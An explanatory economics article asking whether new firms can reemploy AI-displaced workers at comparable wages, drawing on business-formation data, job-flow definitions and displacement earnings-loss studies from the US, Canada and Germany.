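# Can New Firms Reemploy Workers Displaced by AI at Comparable Wages?

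## The question and the measures needed to answer it

Job displacement is the loss of an established job, through no fault or choice of the worker, because the employer closes, cuts staff or eliminates the position. Most displaced workers find another job, but many earn less in it. As companies hand more tasks to artificial intelligence (AI), economists and investors have begun to debate where displaced workers will go next and whether new companies will hire them.

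Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, thinks AI will probably strengthen the labor market. In a short Apollo note from March 2026, *New Business Formation Exploding Higher*, he argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have caused a surge in new American businesses by making companies much cheaper and simpler to launch. "As these firms scale, they will create jobs," he wrote. In April, Slok (2026), in *AI Adoption Is Driving Business Formation*, split the weekly figures by industry and found that new firms were multiplying faster where AI adoption is high. By June, he was also arguing that cheaper technology raises demand for human work, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, as Burleigh (2026) reported in *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs*. But employers cited AI in about 22% of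 the job cuts they announced through August 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026).

Andy Tang, a partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Draper Associates, said the startups he spoke with in February 2026 were cutting their engineering teams by a third on average (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*, 2026). Many found that spending on AI produced three to five times as much code at a nominal cost, and was a better investment than hiring more staff. "You don't need nearly as many engineers," Tang said, and he thinks most other knowledge work is easy to replace too.

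Slok is talking about the number of new companies and Tang about the number of people in each, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Employment at new companies is the product of these two numbers. If the average startup needs a third fewer people, the number of startups has to rise by half to keep total employment the same. Neither man has evidence on both numbers. Tang has a set of conversations, mostly about engineers. Slok has a count of business applications, which are requests for a federal tax number, and few applicants go on to hire anyone.

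Few business applications are expected to lead to hiring within a year. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that applications averaged 495,666 a month from January 2025 through October 2026, about 70% above the 2018–2019 level. But only 6.8% of applicants in October 2026 said they planned to pay wages. The US Census Bureau's monthly *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projects that about one in eighteen applicants from both September and October will have a payroll within four quarters. Indicators of future hiring can also move in opposite directions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, applications that the Census Bureau considers likely to lead to hiring were up 15.1% in January 2026 from a year earlier, while applications with explicit hiring plans were down 4.4%. AI may be letting companies that look like employers put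 off hiring, but two growth rates from one month can't establish that.

Even an agreed count of the jobs new firms create would answer only part of the question. The jobs also have to last, because a firm that closes in its second year leaves its staff looking for work again. They have to pay wages comparable to what displaced workers earned before, and some of them have to go to those workers, not only to new graduates and people who already have jobs. A large supply of short-lived jobs can sustain total employment, but a worker who goes through four of them in six years may never return to their previous salary.

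Each of these is worth checking separately. *Firm age and job creation in the US*, a review from the labor research institute IZA, attributes all recent US employment growth to young firms, but also finds that they offer less job security because more of them close and their staff turns over faster. Young firms hire people without jobs at a higher rate than older firms do. From 2000 to 2020, such hires averaged 11.8% of employment per quarter at young firms, against 6.6% at older ones. This may help displaced workers less than it suggests, because people without jobs are disproportionately young, many of them straight out of school, and young firms hire relatively few older workers. Older displaced workers have the most trouble finding work. In January 2026, 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 had a new job, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'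 *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026).

### Jobs, hires and churn

Claims about job creation often mix up several quantities. An invented town with four workplaces keeps them apart. Over one year its employment goes from 120 to 124:

| Workplace | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Hires | Departures | Jobs created | Jobs destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, 40 years old | 100 | 80 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
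| Software firm, 4 years old | 20 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New bakery | 0 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| New branch of an old supermarket chain | 0 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Town | 120 | 124 | 42 | 38 | 24 | 20 |

Gross job creation is the number of jobs that opening and growing employers add, here 24. Job destruction is the number that closing and shrinking employers remove, here 20. Net job creation is the difference, 4. Hires total 42, more than any of these, because employers also replace people who leave. The 18 hires beyond the 24 needed for job creation are worker churn, as are the 18 departures beyond the 20 needed for job destruction. A report of 42 hires, 24 new jobs or 4 new jobs would therefore be accurate.

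The net figure is the least useful to the people who left the factory, because the town could gain 4 jobs overall whether all of them found work there or none did. Gross job creation comes closer to measuring the openings available to them. Churn also adds openings, but each one exists because somebody else left a job, and that person may be looking for work too.

Job destruction includes jobs that disappear when workers leave and are not replaced, so a count of layoffs would understate it. Burleigh reported that the payments company Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023 and shrank from around 4,500 people to 3,500, as about 20% of its staff left each year without being replaced.

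Gross job flows are much larger than net flows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports that private employers created 7.8 million jobs in the last quarter of 2025 and destroyed 7.2 million, for a net gain of 593,000. The agency's *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026* reports that they created 7.4 million and destroyed 7.3 million in the next quarter. Most of the net gain disappeared, although gross creation fell by only about 5%. Hires are higher still, at 5.2 million in May 2026 alone, including government, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

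A comparison with annual displacement needs the annual figure for gross job creation, not the sum of four quarterly figures. The sum is larger because it includes jobs that appear and disappear within the year. For example, a beach café that opens every summer creates jobs in one quarter and destroys them in another, but adds none to a count that runs from March to March.

### Firm age, firm size and new branches

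A town's new bakery and a new branch of an existing supermarket chain are both new establishments, meaning single places of work, but only the bakery is a new firm. The Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, which covers the main US series on firm age, gives a firm the age of its oldest establishment at the time the firm came into existence. Opening a branch later does not reset that age, so the branch's jobs count as jobs created by an old firm. The agency's *BDS FAQ* defines a startup as a firm of age zero with no previous employment and only brand-new establishments, so a company assembled by buying ten existing stores does not qualify. The data also do not count a firm as having died when another company absorbs it.

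The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 338,000 establishment births in the last quarter of 2025, with about a million jobs. Some of those establishments were new branches of existing firms, so new firms created only some of the jobs.

A startup is a firm in its first year with employees. A young firm is usually one up to five years old, but cut-offs vary by study, and the IZA review uses ten years. Small firms are not always young. A family restaurant that has employed eight people since 1985 is small, but it is old and adds no jobs. *Firm age and job creation in the US* reports that from 1988 to 2018, firms up to ten years old added an average of 2.1 million net jobs a year with less than a quarter of all employment, while older firms lost 0.6 million. The difference by size was much smaller, with firms of fewer than 500 employees adding about 1 million jobs a year and larger firms adding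 0.4 million. Small firms add more jobs largely because most young firms are small.

The startups' record partly reflects how jobs are counted, though. A workplace that did not exist last year has no jobs to lose, and if it closes, the loss is counted in the next age group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore shows zero losses for establishments under a year old, whatever the state of the economy. The Census Bureau takes one snapshot each March, so it misses a firm that hires its first employee in April and fails in February. The Census figures also come out about two years after the year they describe, which makes them a poor guide to companies founded with the newest AI tools.

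### Three meanings of "comparable wages"

A hypothetical worker, Ana, processes claims at a long-established insurer for $70,000 a year. The insurer abolishes her position, and three years later she earns $72,000 at a four-year-old firm. Is her new wage comparable to her old one?

Measured against her old wage, yes: she is 3% ahead. (If prices rose 6% in the meantime, her old salary would now be worth $74,200, and the gain turns into a loss.)

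Ana still earns less than she would have without the layoff. Colleagues with the same record who kept their jobs have had three years of raises and now make $80,000, and Ana makes 10% less. Economists call this $8,000 gap an earnings loss, and it can persist long after a worker has passed her old salary.

The remaining comparison is with what an older firm would pay Ana now. Suppose the best offer she could get from one is also $72,000. Then her whole $8,000 loss comes from losing the insurance job. If the older firm had offered $75,000, then $3,000 of her loss would come from working at a young firm and $5,000 from the layoff. A claim that startups pay "as well as anyone" can be true by this measure even if every displaced worker they hire earns far less than before.

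Official statistics mostly compare new pay with the old wage, because survey takers can ask for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years. It included anyone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the position or shift was eliminated. Two-thirds of the 3.3 million had work again in January 2026. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least their old wage, down from about 62% two years earlier. Only 1.6 million people had made such a move, so roughly 0.8 million of the 3.3 million had at least matched their old pay in a new full-time job, assuming that those who did not report their earnings did about as well as those who did. The 49% also covers employers of every age, so it does not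 measure what new firms paid.

### How researchers estimate a wage that nobody received

The other two measures depend on what Ana would have earned if the layoff had not happened, or if she had joined a different employer. Economists cannot observe these wages, so they estimate them from data on other people.

Researchers usually use an event study to estimate what displaced workers would have earned without the layoff. They label the year of each worker's layoff year zero, then compare the worker's pay, from several years before to many years after, with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. If the two groups' pay was already diverging before year zero, something besides the layoff was affecting it. The employer may have been failing and frozen raises, or it may have laid off its weakest workers first. Many studies address this second possibility by looking only at mass layoffs,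 which are large, sudden cuts in one employer's workforce, because an employer that cuts a third of its staff at once has less room to choose who goes. Researchers often require the workforce to fall by about 30%, though each study sets its own threshold.

A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts one group's change over time from another's. Suppose displaced workers' average pay falls from $60,000 to $54,000 while that of similar workers who kept their jobs rises from $62,000 to $66,000. The displaced workers' pay fell by $6,000 and the other group's rose by $4,000, so the estimated loss is $10,000. Counting only the $6,000 fall would leave out the raises the displaced workers missed, and counting the whole $12,000 gap afterward would include the $2,000 gap that already existed. The estimate depends on the assumption that the displaced workers would otherwise have had the same $4,000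 raise. An event study of this kind repeats the subtraction for every year before and after displacement. Economists can use the same method on companies, for instance by comparing startups whose tasks AI can largely do with startups whose tasks it mostly cannot, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

It is harder to measure what an older firm would pay the same person, because young and older firms employ different people. Suppose older firms pay $60,000 on average and young ones $48,000, a raw gap of 20%. Some of that gap may exist only because young firms hire less experienced staff, whom any employer would pay less. A worker fixed effect addresses this by giving each person a baseline, a single number that captures everything about them that stays the same from job to job. The researcher then measures how far a person's pay departs from that baseline when they work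 at a young firm. In practice, the estimate comes from people who switch between older and young firms. If those who move from older to young firms typically take a 5% cut, and those who move the other way gain about as much, the same-worker gap is about 5%, and the rest of the 20% reflects differences in the people each type of firm employs. Economists use the same technique to estimate an employer pay premium, the part of pay that a person gets from working at a particular employer and would lose by leaving.

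A fixed effect removes only the influence of traits that don't change over time. It doesn't account for a skill that someone picked up last year, or one that lost its value when software began to do the task. It also relies on people who change employers, many of whom chose to. A programmer who leaves a bank for a startup has usually compared the two jobs, while a displaced worker may have only one offer. Even if the pay gap is small among people who switched by choice, it could be much larger for Ana.

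## How much workers lose after a mass layoff

Most estimates of what a layoff costs workers follow a study of Pennsylvanians who lost their jobs in the early and mid-1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) linked 13 years of quarterly pay records to information about the workers' employers. It found that people who had spent at least six years with a firm and left during a mass layoff were still earning about 25% less than expected six years later, with little sign of the gap closing.

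### The Pennsylvania study

The sample consists of people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. State pay records do not include the reason a worker left, so Jacobson and colleagues counted a departure between 1980 and 1986 as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment in the following year was more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

They also kept only people with some Pennsylvania wages in every calendar year. Someone with no recorded pay might be unemployed, retired or living in another state. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's pay records again, so the 25% applies to people who later found at least some work there.

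The comparison group is 14,028 people who met the same conditions and stayed with their employers through 1986. To separate the effect of a layoff from everything else that moves a person's pay, Jacobson and colleagues fitted an equation to each worker's earnings in each quarter:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in quarter t.
- αᵢ is worker i's baseline, the worker fixed effect.
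- γₜ is whatever raised or lowered everyone's pay in that quarter, such as a recession.
- βxᵢₜ adjusts for age and sex, because a 30-year-old's pay usually grows faster than a 50-year-old's.
- Dᵏᵢₜ is 1 if worker i left the firm exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k stand for quarters before the departure. For people who stayed, D is always 0.
- δₖ is the average effect of displacement on earnings k quarters after the departure. These are the numbers the study is after, and Σₖ means that the equation has one such term for every value of k.
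- εᵢₜ is what the other terms leave unexplained, such as a quarter with unusual overtime.

The effect on pay twelve quarters after a job loss, δ₁₂, is estimated from workers who lost their jobs at different times. For a machinist who lost his job in the first quarter of 1982, it uses his pay in early 1985. For a clerk who lost hers in the first quarter of 1981, it uses her pay in early 1984. The estimates run from 20 quarters before the job loss to 26 quarters after it. Pay from before that period sets the baseline, so a decline that began two years before the job loss counts as part of the pay loss.

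The workers' pay did begin to fall behind about three years before they left, and by their last quarter it was some $1,000 below the expected level, in 1987 dollars. Part of the reason is that their employers were putting them on temporary layoff more often. Earnings then dropped sharply, recovered partway and leveled off after about the third year. Six years after the workers left, their earnings were still $1,500 a quarter below the expected level. Employers might have chosen to lay off people whose pay was growing slowly anyway, so Jacobson and colleagues also ran a version that gives each worker a separate growth trend, and the estimated loss was larger.

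Because pay starts falling before the layoff, a simple before-and-after comparison understates the loss. With only one year of pre-layoff pay data, the estimated loss would have been nearly 50% smaller. Some of the workers who matched their old pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey may have matched a wage that had already fallen.

Pennsylvania's job market was also weak. Unemployment in the western half of the state reached double digits, and people who lost jobs around Pittsburgh fared worse than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss would have been only 30% smaller if the job market across the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's. That would still leave a loss of about 17%.

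### Recessions and good times

National Social Security records show a similar pattern over a much longer period. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester used them to follow people who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more. Those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s initially earned over 30% less than similar workers who stayed with their employer through the layoff year and the next two years. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) reports that the gap was still 15 to 20% after 20 years.

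Davis and von Wachter used the same records and method to compare layoffs in recessions with layoffs in expansions. They looked at men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005. In the first year, men laid off in recessions lost 39% of their previous earnings, and men laid off in expansions lost 25%. The two groups recovered at about the same pace, so the men laid off in recessions stayed further behind. Ten to 20 years later, their losses were still 15 to 20%, compared with about 10% for men laid off in expansions.

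Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay over 20 years if the unemployment rate was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses. The difference was greatest for men in their twenties, who lost 1.7 years of pay if they were laid off in an expansion and 4.0 if they were laid off in a recession. Women lost somewhat less than men on average, 1.5 years of pay compared with 1.7.

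Unemployment accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in third-year losses between layoff years, but it still matters for AI layoffs. When a company replaces its claims department with AI in a healthy economy, the workers can look for jobs while other companies are hiring. If many companies do this at once, the layoffs could push up unemployment, and each worker's loss would probably be larger.

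### Later estimates from Washington, Ohio and Canada

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs around the Great Recession, between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with one employer. Five years later they earned 16% less than the comparison group, mostly because their hourly wages were lower. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* (Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2025) found a long-run loss of 22% for people displaced in Ohio between 2002 and 2008. The working-paper version gives this as the loss after four years.

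Estimates from other countries fall in a similar range. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2023, revised October 2025) compares Canada with earlier results from the United States and Europe. In those earlier results, earnings losses range from 18% to 46% in the year of separation and from 10% to 30% five years later. Canadians who left shrinking employers between 2008 and 2010 earned 28% less a year later and 11% less after six years.

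| Study | Place and years of job loss | Minimum time with employer | Comparison group | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvania, 1980–1986 | 6 years | Stayed with their employer through 1986 | 25% after six years |
| Von Wachter, Song and Manchester | United States, early 1980s | 3 years | Stayed in the layoff year and the next two | Over 30% at first, 15–20% after 20 years |
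| Davis and von Wachter | United States, men, 1980–2005 | 3 years | Stayed in the layoff year and the next two | 25–39% in year one, 10–20% after 10 to 20 years |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–2010 | 6 years | Stayed through 2014 and claimed unemployment benefits at least once | 16% after five years |
| Birinci and colleagues | Canada, 2008–2010 | 6 years | Stayed through 2014 | 28% after one year, 11% after six |

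Differences in how long workers must have held their jobs to be included in a study explain little of the variation in estimated losses. Davis and von Wachter found only slightly larger losses for men with at least six years in the job than for those with at least three. The Pennsylvania and Washington studies both required six years, and both states had high unemployment (Washington's was still around 10% in 2010), yet long-run losses were 25% in Pennsylvania and 16% in Washington.

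Some of that difference may come from who was in the comparison groups. Everyone in Washington's main comparison group had claimed unemployment benefits at some point, usually during a short temporary layoff. Lachowska and colleagues chose them because people with some risk of losing their jobs resemble displaced workers more closely than people with none. The comparison workers' pay may also have grown more slowly, which would make the displaced workers' loss look smaller.

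Losses may also depend on industry. In Pennsylvania, workers laid off from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year five years later, while those from finance and services were losing $2,530. A state where most of the laid-off workers are steelworkers will therefore have a larger average loss than one where most are office staff, even if each group loses the same amount in both states. The losses in finance and services are probably the better guide to the effects of AI, which threatens more desk jobs than mill jobs, but the figures come from one state in the 1980s.

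The studies also differ in how they treat people without work. The Pennsylvania and Washington studies included only workers with some earnings every year. Davis and von Wachter counted years with no earnings, which raises the estimated loss but also includes men who had stopped looking for a job.

### What a typical loss adds up to

Take a worker who would have earned $60,000 a year, after inflation, for the next ten years. A mass layoff cuts that by 30% in the first year. The loss shrinks in equal steps to 20% by the fifth year and then stays there.

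A dollar lost in ten years matters less than a dollar lost today, because today's dollar could have earned interest in the meantime. Davis and von Wachter discount at 5% a year, leaving the first year's loss as it is, dividing the second year's by 1.05, the third year's by 1.05 squared, and so on. The same method gives:

| Year | Loss rate | Loss | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $18,000 | $18,000 |
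| 2 | 27.5% | $16,500 | $15,700 |
| 3 | 25% | $15,000 | $13,600 |
| 4 | 22.5% | $13,500 | $11,700 |
| 5 | 20% | $12,000 | $9,900 |
| 6–10 | 20% | $60,000 | $42,700 |
| Total | | $135,000 | $111,600 |

The layoff costs this worker about $111,600, or nearly two years of the old salary. This total assumes that the loss stops shrinking at 20% after year five. If it kept shrinking by 2.5 percentage points a year, the total would be about $96,100.

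From the fifth year on, the worker earns $48,000. A startup would have to offer 25% more to bring them up to $60,000, so even a good raise could leave them well short. Few people follow such a smooth path, though. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) finds that a small number of workers with catastrophic losses drive the average loss, while most workers recover quickly.

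### Layoffs and resignations in the same data

Pay records show that someone left a shrinking firm, but usually not why. Some workers whom researchers count as displaced may have resigned to take better jobs, which would make layoffs look less harmful than they are.

*Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements* (Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, 2019) links US pay records to a Census Bureau survey, covering 2000 to 2006, that asks people why they left their jobs. Among people who left firms that had shrunk by at least 30%, only 55% gave a reason such as a layoff or bankruptcy. 17% said they had quit for another job, and 28% gave other reasons, including retirement and illness.

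Taken at face value, those answers mean the standard method mislabels almost half of its displaced workers, but some people may have resigned for another job because they saw a layoff coming. To estimate how often this happened, Flaaen and colleagues compared shrinking firms with firms whose employment was roughly steady, where people quit for ordinary reasons. In a typical quarter, 2.1% of workers at shrinking firms quit for another job, about three times the rate at steady firms, so about two-thirds of those quits would not have happened without the contraction. By the same calculation, the contraction caused 96% of the departures that workers blamed on a layoff or bankruptcy, and about 85% of all departures from the shrinking firms.

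Flaaen and colleagues then estimated the earnings loss for that 85% alone and found it was almost the same as the standard estimate. People who quit for another job did better than the rest, but too few of them would have left anyway to change the average much.

Whether a study includes people with no earnings mattered far more. More than 40% of the people who left their jobs later went a full calendar year without recorded pay, and many studies drop such people because they may have stopped looking for work. Flaaen and colleagues used the survey answers to add back only those who were still looking, which roughly doubled the estimated long-run loss. Studies that require some earnings every year, as in Pennsylvania and Washington, therefore probably understate the losses of displaced workers who want to work.

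Newer Canadian evidence suggests that resignations matter more than Flaaen and colleagues found. When a worker's pay stops, Canadian employers must file a form giving the reason, and Birinci and colleagues matched these forms to tax records. About 44% of the apparent departures had no form, mostly because the employer had merged or reorganized and its workers appeared under a new company number. Among departures with a form, fewer than half were layoffs.

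Laid-off workers earned 54% less a year later, compared with 22% less for workers who quit and 28% less for everyone the standard method counts. After six years, the losses were about 20% for laid-off workers, 5% for those who quit and 11% for the whole group. Leaving out people with very low earnings reduces the losses considerably, but laid-off workers still lose more than those who quit.

The two studies disagree partly because they treat resignations differently. Flaaen and colleagues count a quit as displacement if the contraction caused it. Birinci and colleagues argue that if these workers had quit under real duress, they would do as badly as those who were laid off, but they do much better. The Canadian average also includes many company reorganizations in which nobody lost a job, while Flaaen and colleagues used worker movements to remove such cases from theirs. The Canadian figures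 for layoffs are the closer match for someone like Ana, whose employer abolished her position, and they suggest that the usual averages understate the losses.

Selection can also work in the other direction, if employers lay off their weakest staff first. Birinci and colleagues found signs of this in Canada, where people laid off in the months before the main wave had earned less beforehand and lost more afterward. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester checked for it by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs with everyone at other firms. That comparison includes workers who kept their jobs, so an employer's choice of whom to lay off cannot distort it. Davis and von Wachter report that the estimated losses were very similar.

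### Comparing with people who never lose a job

A harder problem is that both studies chose their comparison groups by who later stayed with their employer, which nobody can know on the day of a layoff. The Pennsylvania study compared displaced workers with people who stayed with one employer through 1986, and the Washington study compared them with people who stayed through 2014.

Suppose 100 people survive a round of layoffs, each earning $60,000. Over the next six years, 20 of them lose their jobs too and end up earning $45,000 each. The average for all 100 is then $57,000, but a researcher who compares laid-off workers only with the 80 who kept their jobs will use $60,000. If the people laid off in the original round now earn $48,000, their loss is 20% compared with the 80 and about 16% compared with all 100.

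In practice, the difference can be much larger. Krolikowski (2018), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, compared the two approaches using a long-running US household survey. When the comparison group could include people who later lost their own jobs, the estimated long-run loss fell from 25% to as low as 5%. He argues that the usual method treats all later job instability as a result of the first layoff.

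Other tests changed the estimated loss less. When Von Wachter, Song and Manchester expanded the comparison group to include people who had left their employers outside a mass layoff, the estimated loss fell by about a quarter. They concluded that the true loss was closer to the original estimate, since many of those people had lost jobs themselves or left by choice. In Pennsylvania, comparing displaced workers only with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same firm reduced the estimated loss by about 20%, because those colleagues had also fallen behind workers at healthier firms.

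The right comparison depends on what would have happened without the layoff. If Ana would otherwise have kept her job at the insurer until she retired, she should be compared with people who had unbroken careers. If AI was going to eliminate her job within a few years anyway, the layoff only brought the loss forward, and the smaller estimates come closer to the layoff's effect. They would still understate what AI cost her, because without AI she would have kept the job.

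## Why earnings stay low after reemployment

How much new firms can help displaced workers depends on which losses keep their earnings low. A new employer can restore full-time hours immediately, and if it pays all its staff well, the worker may also regain whatever the old firm paid above the going rate. But seniority takes years to rebuild, and a job that suits the worker as well as the last one did may be hard to find.

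Workers in Washington State who lost their jobs earned less at first mainly because they worked fewer hours, and later mainly because they were paid less per hour. Lachowska and colleagues could separate the two because employers there have to report each worker's hours as well as pay. In the first full quarter after the job loss, shorter hours accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in earnings. Five years later, most of these workers were working nearly full hours again, and lower hourly wages accounted for about 70% of the remaining loss. Hourly wages dropped by about 12% at the time of the job loss and were still about 11% below the expected level after five years.

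### The parts of a wage

To find out why hourly wages stayed low, Lachowska and colleagues used a model that splits a wage into parts:

ln wᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + μᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

- ln wᵢⱼₜ is the natural logarithm of worker i's hourly wage at employer j in period t, adjusted for the year and for time in the job. Logarithms turn percentage differences into sums, so a difference of 0.05 means roughly 5%.
- αᵢ is the worker part, which the person takes from job to job.
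- ψⱼ is the employer pay premium, which raises or lowers everyone's pay at employer j by the same percentage.
- μᵢⱼ is the match part, meaning how much more or less this person earns at this employer than αᵢ and ψⱼ predict.
- εᵢⱼₜ is what remains, such as an unusually good year.

The worker part cancels out when the same person changes jobs. The average wage change after displacement is then:

Δ ln w = Δψ + Δμ + d

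Here d is the direct effect of displacement, the loss not explained by changes in employer premium or match. It includes the loss of raises that came with seniority and any reluctance among employers to pay full wages to workers another firm let go.

Ana, for example, would have earned $80,000 at the insurer but earns $72,000 at a young firm. Suppose the insurer paid everyone 5% above the general level and her new employer pays 3% above it, so Δψ is −0.02. She also earned 8% more at the insurer than the model predicts for her, because she knew its old policies better than anyone, and earns only 2% more than predicted at the new firm, so Δμ is −0.06. If d is −0.025, the three add up to −0.105, which corresponds to her 10% loss. If her new employer paid the same 5% premium as the insurer, she would still earn only about $73,500.

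The average wage loss in Washington breaks down in much the same way. In the published version of the study, lost employer premiums account for 17% of the loss, lost matches for more than half (57% in the 2019 working paper), and the direct effect for the remaining quarter.

Employer premiums explain so little because most displaced workers did not end up at lower-paying employers. Lachowska and colleagues sorted employers into five groups by the size of their premium and found that 70% of displaced workers moved to an employer in the same group or a higher one. About 42% had worked for employers in the top group, and two-thirds of those found another top-group employer but still took a pay cut. By the study's estimates, a displaced worker who moved to an employer with the same premium could expect a wage about 16% lower two years after the job loss. To keep the old wage, the worker would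 have had to move to an employer that paid everyone about 28% more. But when people changed jobs without a mass layoff, their wages rose and fell almost exactly in line with the employer's premium.

The 30% who moved to a lower group fared worst. Their wages were about 25% lower, and the smaller premium explains nearly two-thirds of that loss.

Layoffs destroy good matches partly because people tend to stay in jobs that suit them. Someone who tries four employers in their twenties will probably settle at the one where their particular skills earn the most, so a worker with six years in a job has usually found an unusually good match. After a layoff, that worker has to start looking again. Most laid-off workers had not found an equally good match after five years. The direct effect shrank over time, as one would expect if workers were rebuilding seniority, but the match loss did not.

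However, the match part is whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained, so it can include more than the value of the match. Because the worker part is fixed, if a skill loses its value at every employer around the time of a layoff, that loss appears in the model as a lost match. This distinction matters for AI because a new employer might offer a displaced worker a better match but has no reason to pay for a skill that software now supplies.

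### Why other studies give employers a larger role

In Ohio, Moore and Scott-Clayton attribute about a quarter of the long-run earnings loss to lost employer premiums, and about half for people who lost manufacturing jobs. In Washington, lost employer premiums account for only 9% of lost earnings, which is the figure to compare with Ohio's because the Ohio data don't include hours worked.

About half of the gap between the two states comes from whose pay the studies used to estimate each employer's premium. Lachowska and colleagues excluded the displaced workers they were studying, while Moore and Scott-Clayton included their displaced workers' pay from before the layoff because they worried that excluding a firm's lower-paid staff would make its premium look too small. Excluding displaced workers lowers Moore and Scott-Clayton's estimate from 24% to 16%. The gap may also reflect unusually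 high premiums at Ohio's rubber and glass manufacturers. The Washington estimate of the employer share of the wage loss fell from nearly 25% in a 2017 draft to 17% in the published version, so none of these percentages is very precise.

German estimates are much higher. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) uses three decades of social security records on West German men who had spent at least three years in their jobs. After a mass layoff, the wage premium at their new workplaces was about 6% lower and barely recovered over the next 15 years. This explains roughly three-quarters of their wage losses.

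| Study | Workers | Loss explained | Share due to lower employer premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–2010 | Hourly wages after five years | 17% |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–2010 | Earnings after five years | 9% |
| Moore and Scott-Clayton | Ohio, 2002–2008 | Long-run earnings | 16–24% |
| Moore and Scott-Clayton | Ohio manufacturing, 2002–2008 | Long-run earnings | About half |
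| Schmieder and colleagues | West German men, three decades | Daily wages | About 75% |

Schmieder and colleagues examined why their German result differs so much from the one from Washington. Displaced workers in Germany more often came from high-premium employers, so they had more to lose. If they had moved between high-paying and low-paying employers in the same proportions as the Washington workers, the employer share of their losses would have been about 50% instead of 75%. If the Washington workers had followed the German pattern, their employer share would have risen from 15% to a little over 30%.

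Germans who moved to a better-paying employer after a layoff nearly always earned more, while Washington workers who did the same gained much less or took a pay cut. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that formal occupational training makes German workers' skills easier to transfer, so their pay depends less on the match between worker and employer. Schmieder and colleagues suggest that the depth of the 2008 recession may have made Washington unusual. Both explanations are guesses, but if the one about training is right, Washington is the better guide to what a laid-off American can expect from a well-paying new employer.

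The type of firm that is hiring also matters. In the German records, wage losses are larger in recessions, although the workers who lose their jobs and the firms they leave are much the same as in good years. More of the workers end up at low-premium employers in recessions, which accounts for about half of the increase in wage losses. Displaced workers who joined an establishment under five years old lost no more of the employer premium than those who joined an older one. However, some of the young establishments were probably new branches of old companies, which can't be separated from new firms because the data do not link workplaces to their owners.

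### Time without a job

People who find a new job quickly after a mass layoff lose far less in earnings than those who don't. In *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) studied workers in five US states who had spent at least three years with an employer and left in the second quarter of 2005, while it was cutting at least 30% of its staff. They grouped these workers by time without pay before starting with a new employer, and compared them with people who had stayed in their jobs. They excluded anyone who took more than two years to find work.

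Half of the workers who found a new employer did so in the quarter they left their old one, and another 25% did so in the next quarter. Six years later, those who had started a new job within the same quarter had no earnings loss on average. Those who started in the next quarter were earning over $1,000 a quarter less than expected, and those who had gone without work for four quarters or more were earning over $3,000 a quarter less.

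The pattern was similar for people who left their jobs in the boom of 1999 and in the deep recession of 2009, but more people spent a long time out of work in 2009, which raised the average loss.

German workers show the same pattern in their wages. Schmieder and colleagues found that those who went straight into a new job took a pay cut of about 5%, most of which later disappeared. Those who were out of work for one to three months took an initial cut of about 10%, which had shrunk to 6% after five years. Workers with longer gaps between jobs took larger cuts.

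The long-term jobless also end up at lower-paying firms. In the US data, people who changed jobs within a quarter moved to employers whose premiums were about 2% lower, while those out of work for a year or more moved to employers whose premiums were about 14% lower. The lower premium accounts for 69% of that second group's fall in earnings. This share is much higher than the 17% in Washington, but it covers only the minority who were out of work for a long time, whereas the Washington figure is an average over everyone.

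None of this proves that time out of work lowers pay. Employers may hire the strongest candidates first. Someone who is ill or caring for a parent may take longer to find work and also choose a job with shorter hours. Some of the people who started a new job within the quarter may have resigned to take it, as some workers at shrinking firms do.

Fallick and colleagues tested several of these explanations. They repeated the analysis on groups whose members should be more alike in their attachment to work, including men aged 35 to 44 and women who had just had a baby. The pattern held in each group. It also held in strong and weak local job markets, and among people who had left the same firm.

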